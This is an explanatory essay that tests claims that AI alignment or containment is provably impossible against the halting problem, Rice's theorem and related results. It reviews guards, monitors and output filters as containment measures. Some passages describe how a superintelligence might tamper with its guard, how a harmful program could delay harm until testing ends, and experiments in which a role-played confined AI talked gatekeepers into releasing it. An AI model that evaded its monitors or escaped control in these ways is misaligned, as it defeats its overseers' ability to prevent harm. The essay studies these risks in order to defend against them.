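# Claims that AI alignment is provably impossible, and what the theorems behind them show

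## What does an impossibility theorem prove, and when is a premise necessary?

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act in line with what their designers, their users or people at large intend or value. Those groups can want different things, so the word covers several goals. Some papers, and press reports about them, claim that mathematics has already proved alignment impossible. The theorems behind such claims are mostly older than the field. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that some questions about computation have no general method of solution, and Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in the early 1950s. At about the same time, Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule of a certain kind meets a short list of attractive conditions. These theorems are well established, but people dispute what follows from them for AI, which depends on their premises. A premise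 is any condition a proof uses, whether stated or not.

An impossibility theorem is a proof that a list of conditions cannot all hold together. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of more than forty results and conjectures, write that such theorems "boil down to some contradiction". There is a tidy way to write this down, which Endriss and Schmidtlein (2025), in *What's in an axiom?*, use for voting rules. Let I(A) be the set of all candidates that satisfy condition A. The candidates that satisfy several conditions at once are those in the overlap of the sets, and an impossibility theorem is a proof that the overlap is empty:

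I(A₁) ∩ I(A₂) ∩ … ∩ I(Aₙ) = ∅

An empty overlap leaves open which condition to give up. It also leaves open whether anyone needed all of them to begin with.

### Four claims behind one slogan

"Alignment is impossible" can mean that an aligned system cannot exist, that nobody can build one, that nobody can recognise one, or that nobody can specify the values it should have, and each of these claims needs its own proof.

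The strongest claim is that no aligned system can exist, and whether it is true depends heavily on the definition of "aligned". If an aligned system is one that never causes harm, a program that does nothing qualifies. A proof of non-existence therefore needs a stricter definition, such as one that also requires the system to be useful or to satisfy many people whose wishes conflict.

Building a safe system and recognising one are separate problems. A team could build a safe system without being able to prove it is safe, or have a perfect test for safety and never build a system that passes. Specifying the values a system should follow is a third problem. Many people behave decently without being able to write down a complete theory of how to behave, so a failure to state values precisely does not by itself rule out a system that acts on them. A defender of impossibility can fairly reply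 that if nobody can state the goal, it is unclear what builders should aim for or what a test should check.

Containment, which means preventing an AI system from causing harm whatever its aims, is separate from all four. Brcic and Yampolskiy have separate entries for uncontainability, unverifiability, uncontrollability and limits on value alignment. The uncontainability entry rests on a 2021 argument from the theory of computation by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, and the most famous example in the value alignment entry is Arrow's theorem.

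Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can certify safety across the whole class of systems with fully general abilities. The abstract concludes that the obstacle to "verifiably safe AGI" is a structural conflict between generality and certifiable safety, and not just the present limits of engineering. If a headline dropped the word "verifiably", the conclusion would be about whether safe systems can be built rather than whether their safety can be certified. Gumbau Mezquita does not make that broader claim, and writes that the central result "does not imply that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe".

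### Dropping premises one at a time

Suppose someone asks for a number that is an integer, above 3, below 5 and odd. No such number exists, because the only integer strictly between 3 and 5 is 4, which is even. This is a small impossibility theorem with four premises, and we can find out which are necessary by dropping each in turn. The number 3 qualifies without "above 3", 5 qualifies without "below 5", and 4 qualifies without "odd". Each of these numbers is a witness, meaning an example that satisfies all the premises but one and so shows that the missing one is necessary.

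"Integer" has no witness, because only integers can be odd and removing the word admits no new cases. The impossibility does not depend on the word, even though it is true of every odd number and looks like part of the argument.

Mathematicians use the same method on systems of axioms. *Independence*, a set of lecture notes from East Tennessee State University, applies it to six axioms of a miniature geometry. This takes six witnesses, each of which violates one axiom and satisfies the other five. For example, one axiom requires any two lines to share a point, and its witness is ordinary plane geometry, where parallel lines share none.

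Experts sometimes overlook redundant premises. David Hilbert's 1899 foundations of geometry had 21 axioms, and E. H. Moore derived one of them from the other 20 in 1902, according to ETSU. R. L. Devaney's 1989 definition of chaos listed three conditions, and in 1992 five mathematicians showed that two of them imply the third. In work closer to voting theory, Sung and Dimitrov (2005) re-examined a published theorem with five axioms in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of "Who Is a J?"* and found that three were enough.

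If we add "prime" to the list of conditions on the number, there is still no solution, because 4 is neither odd nor prime. Removing either "odd" or "prime" alone still leaves no solution, because the other condition rules out 4, but removing both makes 4 a solution. So whether a premise is necessary depends on which other premises are on the list. Showing that a result holds without one assumption, and separately that it holds without another, does not show that it holds without both.

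A witness is also better evidence that a premise is necessary than a proof that fails without it. When a proof fails without a premise, someone may still find another proof from the remaining premises. A witness rules that out, because it is an example in which the remaining premises hold and the conclusion is false.

Another way to test a premise is to weaken it rather than drop it. Endriss and Schmidtlein quote the economist William Thomson's advice to replace the conditions of an impossibility theorem with weaker versions and see whether the impossibility persists. If it does, the conflict doesn't depend on the full strength of the original conditions. If a slight weakening removes it, the impossibility came mostly from how demanding those conditions were.

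### Needed by the proof, or needed by the system?

So far, "necessary" has meant that the impossibility no longer holds without the premise. People also call a condition necessary to mean that AI systems must satisfy it, for example because of the laws of physics or because a system without it would be useless. These two meanings are independent, and confusing them leads to bad arguments both for and against impossibility. If a proof needs a premise that AI systems don't have to satisfy, developers may be able to avoid the theorem by building systems that violate the premise. If the proof doesn't need a condition, showing that every AI system satisfies it doesn't support the theorem, and showing that real systems violate it doesn't weaken the theorem.

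Endriss and Schmidtlein point out that an axiom is something "obviously true" to a logician and something "obviously desirable" to a voting theorist. Impossibility arguments about AI tend to contain both kinds. The premise that a system can run any program describes the system, so we can check whether it is true. "The safety test never makes a mistake" is instead something we want, and the question is how much error people could accept.

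According to a survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy, Yampolskiy's theorem on the uncontrollability of AI concerns explicit control, in which the AI takes expressed wishes literally. The proof uses paradoxes of self-reference under what they call degenerate conditions, and they add that it also applies to controlling a human being, or even oneself. Explicit control is a premise of the proof, but hardly anyone needs it from an AI. The survey leaves open whether other kinds of control are possible, such as having the AI apply common sense to an instruction or infer the intention behind it.

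### The halting problem

Most of the claims about verification go back to one result about Turing machines. De Mol (2018), in *Turing Machines*, describes these as simple abstract devices for investigating what can and cannot be computed. A Turing machine follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. An ordinary programming language with unlimited memory is Turing-complete, meaning it can compute exactly the same things, so readers can think of programs instead of machines.

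Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to find a single algorithm that takes any program and any input and correctly determines, in finite time, whether the program will finish on that input. A short proof shows that the problem is undecidable, meaning no such algorithm exists. Turing's own paper proved closely related problems undecidable, and the name "halting problem" dates from the 1950s.

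1. Suppose the algorithm exists, and call it H.
2. Use H to write a new program, D. Given the text of a program p, D runs H to find out whether p halts when its input is its own text. If H answers "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs forever", D stops.
3. Run D on its own text. If H answers that D halts, D loops. If H answers that D runs forever, D stops.
4. H is wrong about D in either case, so H does not exist.

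This is a diagonal argument because D does the opposite of whatever H predicts for it. It relies on the premises that H always gives an answer, that the answer is always right, that H covers every program (including ones that contain H), and that memory has no limit.

Witnesses are easy to find. If H doesn't always have to answer, it can run the program and wait, which gives a correct "halts" for every program that halts and no answer for the rest. If memory is limited, the problem becomes decidable. A deterministic machine with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many configurations, so it must either stop or return to an earlier configuration and repeat itself forever. H only has to watch for the repeat. This proves that unlimited memory is a necessary premise, but the method is impractical. A machine with a million two-state parts can have 2^1,000,000 configurations, a number about three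 hundred thousand digits long, and nobody can watch for that long. Witnesses in general have this weakness, because they show where a theorem stops applying, but those cases may not be useful to anyone.

### Rice's theorem

Halting is only one thing to ask about a program. Rice's theorem extends undecidability to nearly every question about what programs compute. It applies to any property that meets two conditions:

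- The property is non-trivial: at least one program has it and at least one lacks it.
- The property is semantic: it depends only on what a program computes, regardless of how its code is written. If two programs compute the same thing, both have the property or both lack it.

For every such property, no algorithm correctly decides, for all programs, which ones have it.

Skulrattanakulchai (2011), in *Rice's Theorem*, proves this by turning any such algorithm into a solution of the halting problem. Suppose an algorithm R decides the property. Assume that a program that never produces anything lacks the property (if not, work with the opposite property), and pick some program T that has it. To find out whether a program M halts on input w, we can write a new program that takes any input x, runs M on w, and then runs T on x. If M halts, the new program computes the same thing as T, so it has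 the property. If M runs forever, the new program never reaches T and produces nothing, so it lacks the property. Running R on the new program would therefore determine whether M halts on w. No algorithm can determine this in every case, so R cannot exist.

The University of Notre Dame's *Homework 7* (2024) asks computer science students to show that both conditions are necessary, which takes one short counterexample for each. If every program has a property, an algorithm that always answers "yes" decides it. If the property concerns the code rather than the behaviour, inspecting the code may be enough. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of a machine whose description has at most 100 states, which can be checked by counting. Gumbau Mezquita adds that safety concerns what a system does, so the semantic condition holds in the cases people care about. That seems right, although builders can sometimes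 require a feature of the code that guarantees the behaviour.

Non-triviality bears directly on the four claims. To apply Rice's theorem to safety, one has to assume that some program is safe. An argument from Rice's theorem therefore cannot end in the conclusion that no safe system exists, because it starts from the premise that one does. (The safe program may of course be a useless one.)

The theorem also has a tacit premise that the algorithm must work on all programs. Accepting only programs written in some restricted style removes that premise, but it can also exclude legitimate programs, as another University of Notre Dame exercise shows. The exercise idealises the Power of 10, a set of rules for mission-critical code from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, by assuming that every compliant program halts and that an algorithm can tell which programs comply. An algorithm can then identify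 the compliant programs that reject their own text by checking that a program complies, running it on its own text and waiting for it to halt. But no compliant program can do this, because it would have to accept its own text exactly when it rejects it. Any set of rules with these two features therefore excludes some program that would do a legitimate job.

### Sound and complete checkers

Here, a checker is an algorithm that examines a system and approves or rejects it. It is sound if it never approves an unsafe system, and complete if it never rejects a safe one. Rice's theorem shows that no checker can be sound and complete and always reach a verdict if "safe" is a non-trivial semantic property and the checker must handle every program.

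Each of those three demands is a necessary premise, because without it some checker can meet the other two. Without completeness, a checker that rejects everything will do, since it never approves an unsafe system. Without soundness, a checker that approves everything will do. Without the demand for a verdict, a checker that never answers is both sound and complete, since it makes no mistakes of either kind. All three checkers are useless, however. The lecture slides in the University of Maryland's *Static Analysis* (2024) make much the same point about tools that examine code without running it, noting that an analysis that raises an alarm about everything is "trivially sound".

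So proving a premise necessary does not show that there is a good way out. That takes better witnesses, which exist in ordinary software. A typical task is to make sure that text from an untrusted source never reaches a sensitive command. The University of Maryland slides describe a simple checker that gives each variable a single label, "tainted" or "untainted". If a variable first holds untrusted input and is then overwritten with the harmless word "hello!" before the program prints it, the checker raises a false alarm. A finer checker, which labels the variable afresh at each assignment, approves the program, though other false alarms remain. No checker can close the gap between what is safe and what it can approve for all programs, but better checkers can narrow it for the programs people write.

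Teachers of the subject disagree about whether analysis tools are sound in practice. According to course slides from Texas A&M University, most are designed to be sound, even though this produces false alarms. According to slides from the University of Maryland, almost any useful tool is neither sound nor complete, but comes closer to one than the other. The disagreement matters for AI because a checker that is only nearly sound gives no guarantee.

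### No method for every system, or some system beyond every method?

"No key opens every lock" is a different statement from "some lock has no key". The halting problem and Rice's theorem are statements about keys. For every algorithm there is a program on which it fails, and a different algorithm may fail on a different program:

for every algorithm A, there is a program p on which A fails.

Popular accounts often turn this round:

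there is a program p on which every algorithm A fails.

Whether any single program halts is a decidable question, because one algorithm always answers "yes", another always answers "no", and one of the two is right about that program. We may not know which one is right, but that difficulty is different from undecidability. Tools can also settle some individual cases. The T2 Temporal Prover, for instance, could prove automatically that certain routines in Windows device drivers always finish.

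Defenders of impossibility can answer that a lucky guess is no help because people want a proof. For this they have a stronger theorem, Kurt Gödel's result of 1931, which Gumbau Mezquita cites. It shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic, with axioms that an algorithm can list, leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. So an AI system might be safe even though a given set of axioms is too weak to prove it. The order of the words matters here too. For every such set of axioms there is a statement it cannot settle, but a stronger set can settle that statement and will leave others unsettled.

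The same reversal affects finite machines. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though the search is hopelessly long in the worst case. The paper shows that no algorithm can decide whether a safety property holds across all possible finite configurations. Gumbau Mezquita argues that only this universal guarantee is worth having, because an AI able to rewrite itself may turn into any of the other configurations. This argument also assumes that the builders place no limit on how the system may rewrite itself.

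## Does the halting problem show that a superintelligence cannot be contained?

In the best-known argument from the halting problem to AI, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that nobody can fully contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system far more capable than the best human minds. The paper's first version (2016) has the same theorem, but its abstract calls containment impossible "in principle", while the 2021 abstract narrows the claim to "total containment". The narrower wording is closer to what the proof supports, although "total" covers several separate requirements.

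### From halting to harm

In the model that Alfonseca and colleagues use, a superintelligent machine runs a program R on an input D, which represents the state of the world, and acts according to the output. The machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that R will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. They divide this task between two functions:

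- Harm(R, D) answers TRUE if running R on D would harm people, and FALSE if it would not.
- Control(R, D) consults Harm, then blocks R if the answer is TRUE and lets it run if the answer is FALSE.

The theorem is that Harm cannot exist. The proof uses a program named HaltHarm, which takes a Turing machine T and an input I.

1. Suppose Harm exists, always answers and is always right.
2. HaltHarm runs T on I. If that run ever finishes, HaltHarm goes on to HarmHumans(), an operation that harms people and takes a finite time.
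3. Running T on I harms nobody, because T only reads and writes symbols on its own tape. So HaltHarm harms people exactly when T halts on I.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm with the input (T, I). TRUE means that T halts on I, and FALSE means that it runs forever.
5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem. No algorithm can do that, so Harm does not exist.

This proof is correct. Alfonseca and colleagues extend it from programs in general to a superintelligence by adding Assumption 2. The assumption requires that R can simulate a universal Turing machine (a machine that can run any program it receives), that D includes every input such a machine can run, and that R's language contains at least one explicit operation HarmHumans(). They conclude that the containment problem is incomputable, meaning that no single algorithm solves every instance.

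The proof needs a machine in which the result of an arbitrary computation can trigger a real harmful act, as in HaltHarm. The ability to simulate any program is not enough. An interpreter that runs any program on any input inside a sealed simulation, with no way of acting on the world, is universal but never harms anyone, so the right answer from Harm is always FALSE. Assumption 2 is probably meant to include the ability to trigger harm, but this is a separate condition from the ability to simulate any program, and builders may be able to control it.

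### Dropping the premises of the theorem

The proof assumes that Harm covers every program, always returns an answer, misses no harmful program and blocks no harmless one. It also assumes that programs can run for any length of time and that a single algorithm must handle all of them. Dropping any one of these assumptions makes it possible to meet the others, though some of the resulting procedures are of little use.

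Suppose first that programs may only contain loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts. Such programs always finish, so Harm can simulate R on D and check whether it reaches HarmHumans(). The theorem therefore doesn't apply to these programs when the input is given, but whether such a program is harmless on every input is still undecidable. Consider a program that reads a number n, runs T on I for n steps, and calls HarmHumans() if T has halted by then. It always finishes, and it is harmful for some n exactly when T halts on I. This is a problem for developers, who want a guarantee before they know what inputs a system will receive.

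If Harm doesn't always have to return an answer, it can run R on D in isolation. It will eventually report every harmful program and clear every harmless program that finishes. It will never clear a harmless program that runs forever, which is a problem because many useful programs, such as operating systems, are meant to run indefinitely.

If Harm may miss harmful programs or block harmless ones, a trivial checker that approves or blocks everything is enough, as before. A more useful checker approves a program only if its text contains no harmful operation and no means of loading further code. It never approves a harmful program, but it rejects some harmless ones, such as a program with a harmful operation on a branch that never runs. It also reads the program without running it, although Alfonseca and colleagues write that a solution must simulate the program. *Computability Classes for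 Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives a similar example for halting. A checker that accepts only programs that finish within 100 steps never accepts one that runs forever, but it rejects every program that would have finished later.

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that in the best case we face "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding whether a machine is harmful. The theorem does rule out a checker that makes no errors, but all of the errors could be false alarms. Such a checker would fail to approve some safe programs, which is the subject of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026).

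A time limit also makes the problem decidable. Harm can run R on D for 100 steps to find out whether it harms anyone in that time. Hamlen and colleagues point out that this kind of question is decidable even for all inputs at once, because a program can read at most 100 symbols in 100 steps, which leaves finitely many cases. With an alphabet of two symbols, there are 2^100 cases, or about 10^30, which is far too many to try.

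A harmful program can also pass a test by delaying the harm until the test ends. A proof in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) does this with a "slow copy" of a program, which wastes a chosen number of steps and then does whatever the original does. Someone therefore has to switch the system off or check it again when the tested period ends.

The last premise is that one algorithm must handle every case. Without it, people can prove systems safe one at a time and invent a new argument whenever the old ones fail. How far this approach can go is an empirical question. The example Alfonseca and colleagues used to illustrate the difficulty of containment has since become good evidence on that question.

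### Preventing harm without predicting it

Control decides whether to allow a program before it starts, so it has to determine what the program will do. Containment in the ordinary sense doesn't require this. A guard could let HaltHarm run, check each operation before it executes, and stop the program if the operation is HarmHumans(). If T halts on I, the guard steps in at that point, and if T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches HarmHumans(). Nobody is harmed in either case, and the guard never has to work out in advance whether T halts.

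Computer security has long enforced rules that cannot be verified in advance. Hamlen and colleagues observe that guaranteeing beforehand that a program will never do some prohibited thing is equivalent to solving the halting problem. Monitors still enforce such rules by intervening when the program is about to break them.

A developer can also build the guard into the program. Hamlen and colleagues describe a rewriter that takes any program and returns a version that checks before every step whether that step would break a given rule, and stops if it would. In their example, the rule protects the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads at startup. The rewriter always finishes, and it never has to determine whether the original program was dangerous.

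The same method applies to HarmHumans(). Control, as Alfonseca and colleagues define it, is incomputable. But a computable procedure can turn any program into a guarded version that never carries out HarmHumans(). If the original program was harmless, the guarded version behaves the same way but runs more slowly. So the theorem is about predicting harm, and it applies to containment only because the definition of "containable" requires prediction.

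There is some merit to the objection that a harmful program should not get to act at all, even up to the last moment before the harm. Hamlen and colleagues note that a monitor may discover a violation arbitrarily late and may then have to undo a half-finished job, whereas a check in advance finds the problem before the program has done anything. But if the half-finished job is itself harmful, the monitor should have been designed to check for the earlier steps too.

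### What a guard can and cannot enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules this kind of guard can enforce. The guard sees the steps that a program has taken so far and can stop the program before the next one. Schneider proves that it can enforce only safety properties. The term has a technical meaning here, which is that some particular bad thing never happens. Such a rule meets three conditions:

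- It judges each run of the program on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right.
- A run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

"Never carry out HarmHumans()" meets all three conditions, but some other rules that people care about do not. "Everyone who asks for help eventually gets it" fails the last condition, because at any moment the help may still come later. A ban on leaking information fails the first, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the program would have produced had the secret been different.

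A deadline such as "nobody waits more than ten seconds" is a safety property, but a guard cannot enforce it by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. Similarly, switching off an AI system that runs a ventilator or a power grid could itself cause the harm the guard is meant to prevent.

Rewriting a program can sometimes enforce a rule that monitoring it cannot. Hamlen and colleagues describe a computer with a secret file. Untrusted programs may list the contents of the file's directory but must not learn that the file exists. No monitor can enforce exactly this rule, but a rewriter can, by changing the program so that every listing it receives leaves the file out. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and programs that would have reacted to it never learn that it exists.

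All of this depends on conditions that a superintelligence might try to undermine. Schneider assumes that the guard can stop the program and see every relevant step, and that the program cannot tamper with the guard. These are strong assumptions about a system that may be better at computer security than the people who built the guard. If they fail, containment may fail too, but not because of the halting problem.

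The biggest gap is that real harm does not come as a labelled instruction. Schneider discusses a rule against sending messages after reading a file, which takes only two states to write down but works only if the label "send" covers every way of sending a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The label HarmHumans() would have to cover far more. An AI system could harm people through ordinary operations such as sending an email, moving money or giving advice, and whether an email does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next. A guard could prevent harm by email by blocking every message, but that would make the system less useful. Blocking only the harmful emails requires a good understanding of people.

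So the guard answers the theorem under the theorem's own assumptions, but it leaves much of the practical problem of containment unsolved. The remaining difficulty is mostly recognising harm, which would be hard even if every program were certain to halt. The halting problem does return when the output is itself a program. If an AI system writes software for other people to run, anyone who wants to know beforehand whether that software will ever do harm again needs Harm. *Pandora's Toolbox* points out that a dangerous program that cannot run on one computer may still be dangerous on another. The software would therefore need its own guard wherever it runs.

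### Is containment a semantic property?

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects to the argument on different grounds. Rice's theorem covers only semantic properties, and Fox suspects that containment is not one of them. Fox defines a contained machine as one that reveals no dangerous information, either in its output or while it runs. If such a machine is altered to first write a secret on its tape, erase it, and then carry on as before, it still computes the same function, but anyone watching the tape could read the secret. Two programs that compute the same function can therefore differ in whether they are contained, so Rice's theorem does not apply.

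This is a fair criticism of one part of the 2021 paper. Alfonseca and colleagues use Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can decide whether a machine is superintelligent, but they omit the theorem's semantic condition, which is that the property must depend only on the function a program computes. Fox replies that intelligence depends partly on speed. A chatbot that took a year to answer each question would hardly seem intelligent, however good its answers were. Since a fast program and a slow one can compute the same function, Rice's theorem alone doesn't show that intelligence is undecidable.

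The objection is much weaker against the theorem about harm. Fox redefines containment as not leaking information rather than not harming people. More importantly, the proof reduces the halting problem directly to the harm problem without using Rice's theorem, so it holds even if Rice's theorem doesn't apply.

A property that depends on the code can also be undecidable, as Fox accepts. One example is "has an even number of states and never harms anyone". An algorithm that decided this could also decide whether any given program is harmful, because a program with an odd number of states can be given an unused one to make the number even.

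The HaltHarm construction works even for Fox's definition. Replacing HarmHumans() with an instruction to print a secret produces a program that leaks the secret exactly when T halts on I, provided that running T does not itself reveal it. Fox expects containment to be undecidable anyway, but bases this on experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and persuaded human gatekeepers to let it out in three cases out of five. Those experiments are relevant to whether a human guard would keep an AI confined, but not to decidability.

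### Particular programs and arbitrary ones

In February 2021, after the paper had attracted wide press coverage, the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. It mainly argues that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about a particular program. For example, a program that only prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. CSER compares this with mathematics, where no procedure settles every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

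The distinction is sound, but a particular program can be as hard to analyse as arbitrary ones. HaltHarm is a single, very short program, yet no algorithm can tell for every input whether it will do harm. A program that accepts other programs as input and acts on their results has the same difficulty. CSER recognises that this is the purpose of Assumption 2, and answers that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, so an AI could surpass human abilities without running such subroutines. CSER adds that a person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but we don't usually conclude from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

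Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They acknowledge that formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check software, works for restricted classes of programs and inputs, with train scheduling as one application. But they write that such restrictions "cannot be useful" for containing a superintelligence, because it would run on a Turing-complete language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. They say this seems unavoidable if machines are to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

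The paper gives no proof of this claim about what useful systems need. A program written in a Turing-complete language need not use everything the language allows. For example, a model of an epidemic can run for a fixed number of simulated days. The claim is more plausible for a general-purpose assistant that writes and runs its own code, but even that assistant could run each piece of code with a time limit and without access to anything dangerous. It would sometimes have to abandon a calculation that was about to finish, but people have to do that too.

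Defenders of impossibility have a stronger reply in Gumbau Mezquita's argument that a safe system able to rewrite itself may not stay safe. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for certain kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rewritten version has a given property exactly when the original does. A builder might limit the rewriting, but Gumbau Mezquita argues that a system that eventually stops changing is no longer general in the sense that separates artificial general intelligence from narrower AI.

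That answer makes the conflict between generality and safety partly a matter of definition. A system could outperform people at every task they care about without being able to rewrite itself without limit. A guard outside the system also doesn't have to rely on the system staying safe, as long as the system cannot rewrite the guard. But restrictions have to stay in place because, according to *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, lifting any one of the constraints that make its safety problem decidable makes the problem undecidable again.

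The two sides disagree less about practice than about theory. CSER does not claim that advanced AI will be predictable in practice, and says that unintended consequences of complex programs could be a great source of risk. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people already run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety, and that these people are confident for practical purposes that nothing terrible will happen. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, which is reasonable but doesn't depend on the theorem.

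### The busy beaver machines

Alfonseca and colleagues show how hard containment would be by comparing it with a mathematical game. The game uses all Turing machines with n states and two symbols, each started on a blank tape. Some halt and others run forever. Among those that halt, a busy beaver is one that leaves the most symbols on its tape, and S(n) is the largest number of steps that any of them takes. No algorithm can compute S(n) for every n, because anyone who knew S(n) could tell whether an n-state machine halts by running it for S(n) steps.

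When the paper came out, mathematicians knew the answers only for machines with up to four states. The best five-state machine, which two researchers found in 1989, halts after 47,176,870 steps. But about 40 other five-state machines seemed to run forever, and nobody had proved that they did. Alfonseca and colleagues reasoned that if people could not work out how such tiny machines behave, it should be harder still to determine whether a superintelligence with an enormous number of states would harm anyone.

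People have since settled whether each five-state machine halts. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports a proof that S(5) is exactly 47,176,870. Allen Brady, who had solved the four-state case, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the value of S(5). An online collaboration, most of whose members had no academic affiliation, produced the proof, and one of them released it in 2024.

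There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines, but only 181,385,789 remain after removing those that differ from others only in irrelevant ways. The collaboration determined whether each of these halts by writing a series of programs that each handled a large family of machines. Most of these programs look for a set of configurations that includes the machine's starting configuration, that the machine cannot leave, and that contains no halting configuration. The method would work equally well with "harmful" in place of "halting", and proofs of software safety often take this form.

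All of these programs failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them falls into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, so nobody could have found the pattern by running the machine step by step. The proof for another takes almost 7,000 lines. Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the entire argument, including the claim that the list of machines was complete.

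None of this contradicts the undecidability of the halting problem, which concerns all machines rather than a finite list. The proof combined general methods with one-off arguments and did not use an algorithm that works for every machine. It illustrates the role of the premise that one algorithm must handle every case.

The work gets much harder with six states. There are about 33 billion six-state machines, and Blanchard and colleagues report that about 1,214 remained unsettled in 2025, after roughly 2,000 individual proofs. One of these, which they named Antihydra, halts only if a simple sequence of numbers eventually contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. A probabilistic estimate puts the chance of this at less than one in 10^224,000,000, but they had no proof. They predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6), but note that such predictions have a poor record.

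Antihydra was found in a list of all small machines rather than designed to be difficult. This is some evidence against CSER's remark that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. But only about one in 27 million of the six-state machines on the list is unsettled, and those may turn out to be very hard to predict rather than unpredictable in principle.

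The limit is firmer for larger machines. Blanchard and colleagues cite a machine with 748 states that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory. If those axioms are consistent, the machine never halts, but Gödel's theorem implies that this cannot be proved from the axioms themselves. Proving machines safe one at a time would therefore sometimes require new axioms as well as new ideas.

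To find S(n) in the busy beaver problem, mathematicians must determine whether every n-state machine halts, including the most difficult ones. An AI developer needs a safety proof for only one system and can choose which system to build. Size alone doesn't make a program hard to understand, since a program with a million states might only print a long text.

But developers find large neural networks by training rather than writing them line by line, and they mostly choose networks for how well they perform, with little regard for how easy they are to reason about. In that respect, a trained network resembles the machines on the busy beaver list. The theorem doesn't rule out proving that such a network is safe, but the five-state machines give little idea of how much work the proof would take.

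## Can an AI be built so that its safety can be proved?

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever print a number above 100. But anyone can write a program that never prints a number above 100, by making its last step replace any larger number with 100. The proof takes one line and doesn't depend on what the rest of the program does. The property is the same in both cases, but a designer can choose a program that is easy to reason about, while an inspector has to deal with whatever program arrives.

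*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) bases a case for provable alignment on this difference. A 2024 preprint by the same four researchers, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, makes the same core argument, though its title suggests the opposite conclusion.

### Safe parts and safe operations

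In the paper's model, an AI is a program that takes an input and returns an output. A second program, the judge function, takes both the input and the output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. The AI is aligned if the judge function returns "true" for every possible input.

Melo and colleagues use the diagonal argument from the halting problem to prove that no verifier can decide, for every AI, whether it has a given alignment property. They then describe a way to build AIs that provably have the property. A builder starts with a finite set of parts, each proven to have the property, and a finite set of operations for combining them, each proven to preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and the record of its construction serves as the proof. The method can produce infinitely many different systems.

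Their main example is running time. One layer of a neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a network with finitely many layers always finishes. Other properties don't always carry over from the parts to the whole. If two parts never return a number larger than the one they receive, then running one after the other doesn't either. But if each part may return up to twice the number it receives, the two together may return up to four times the original number. A developer who wants to build a harmless AI out of harmless parts needs harmlessness to carry over, and Melo and colleagues don't show that it does.

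### Checking every input or filtering every output

If an AI always finishes and its input has a fixed length of L bits, its alignment is decidable, because a verifier can try all 2^L possible inputs. Melo and colleagues accept that this is impractical for most purposes. They suggest about 2^80 steps as the limit of what is tractable, and an 80-bit input is only ten characters of ordinary text. They mention that checking the regions of inputs in which a network behaves linearly may be quicker, although checking networks is still very hard in the worst case.

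Guaranteed halting is not enough to make alignment decidable, though Melo and colleagues sometimes write as if it were. The limit on input length matters just as much, because harmlessness on every input is undecidable even for programs that always halt.

Their more practical proposal is to filter the AI's outputs. The judge checks each output, and the system returns it if the judge approves. Otherwise, the system returns a substitute that the judge does approve. The combined system is aligned by construction, even if nobody understands how the AI inside it works. However, it takes longer to run and is less useful when the substitute replaces a good answer.

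The proof is correct, but it assumes a lot about the judge:

- Somebody has already written down what counts as acceptable, in a form that a computer can evaluate.
- The judge always reaches a verdict in finite time.
- Every input has at least one acceptable output. For a chatbot this could be a refusal, but an autopilot can't refuse to steer.
- The input and the output contain everything that matters. A judge that sees one answer at a time can't notice that ten harmless answers add up to instructions for something dangerous.

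Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. Their result therefore separates value specification, the problem of stating what we want as a computable test, from the problem of making an AI pass that test. People often treat these as one problem. If we had such a test, Rice's theorem would not prevent us from making an AI that passes it.

Requiring the judge to always reach a verdict also rules out some tests that people would want. If the AI writes software, the judge faces the HaltHarm problem, so it has to reject some harmless programs as well as harmful ones.

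Melo and colleagues compare their filter to Constitutional Classifiers, a method in which a trained model blocks potentially harmful outputs of another model. Both have the same structure, but the trained classifier makes mistakes, so the guarantee is only that outputs pass the classifier, not that they are what its builders meant to allow.

### Agents that run in a loop

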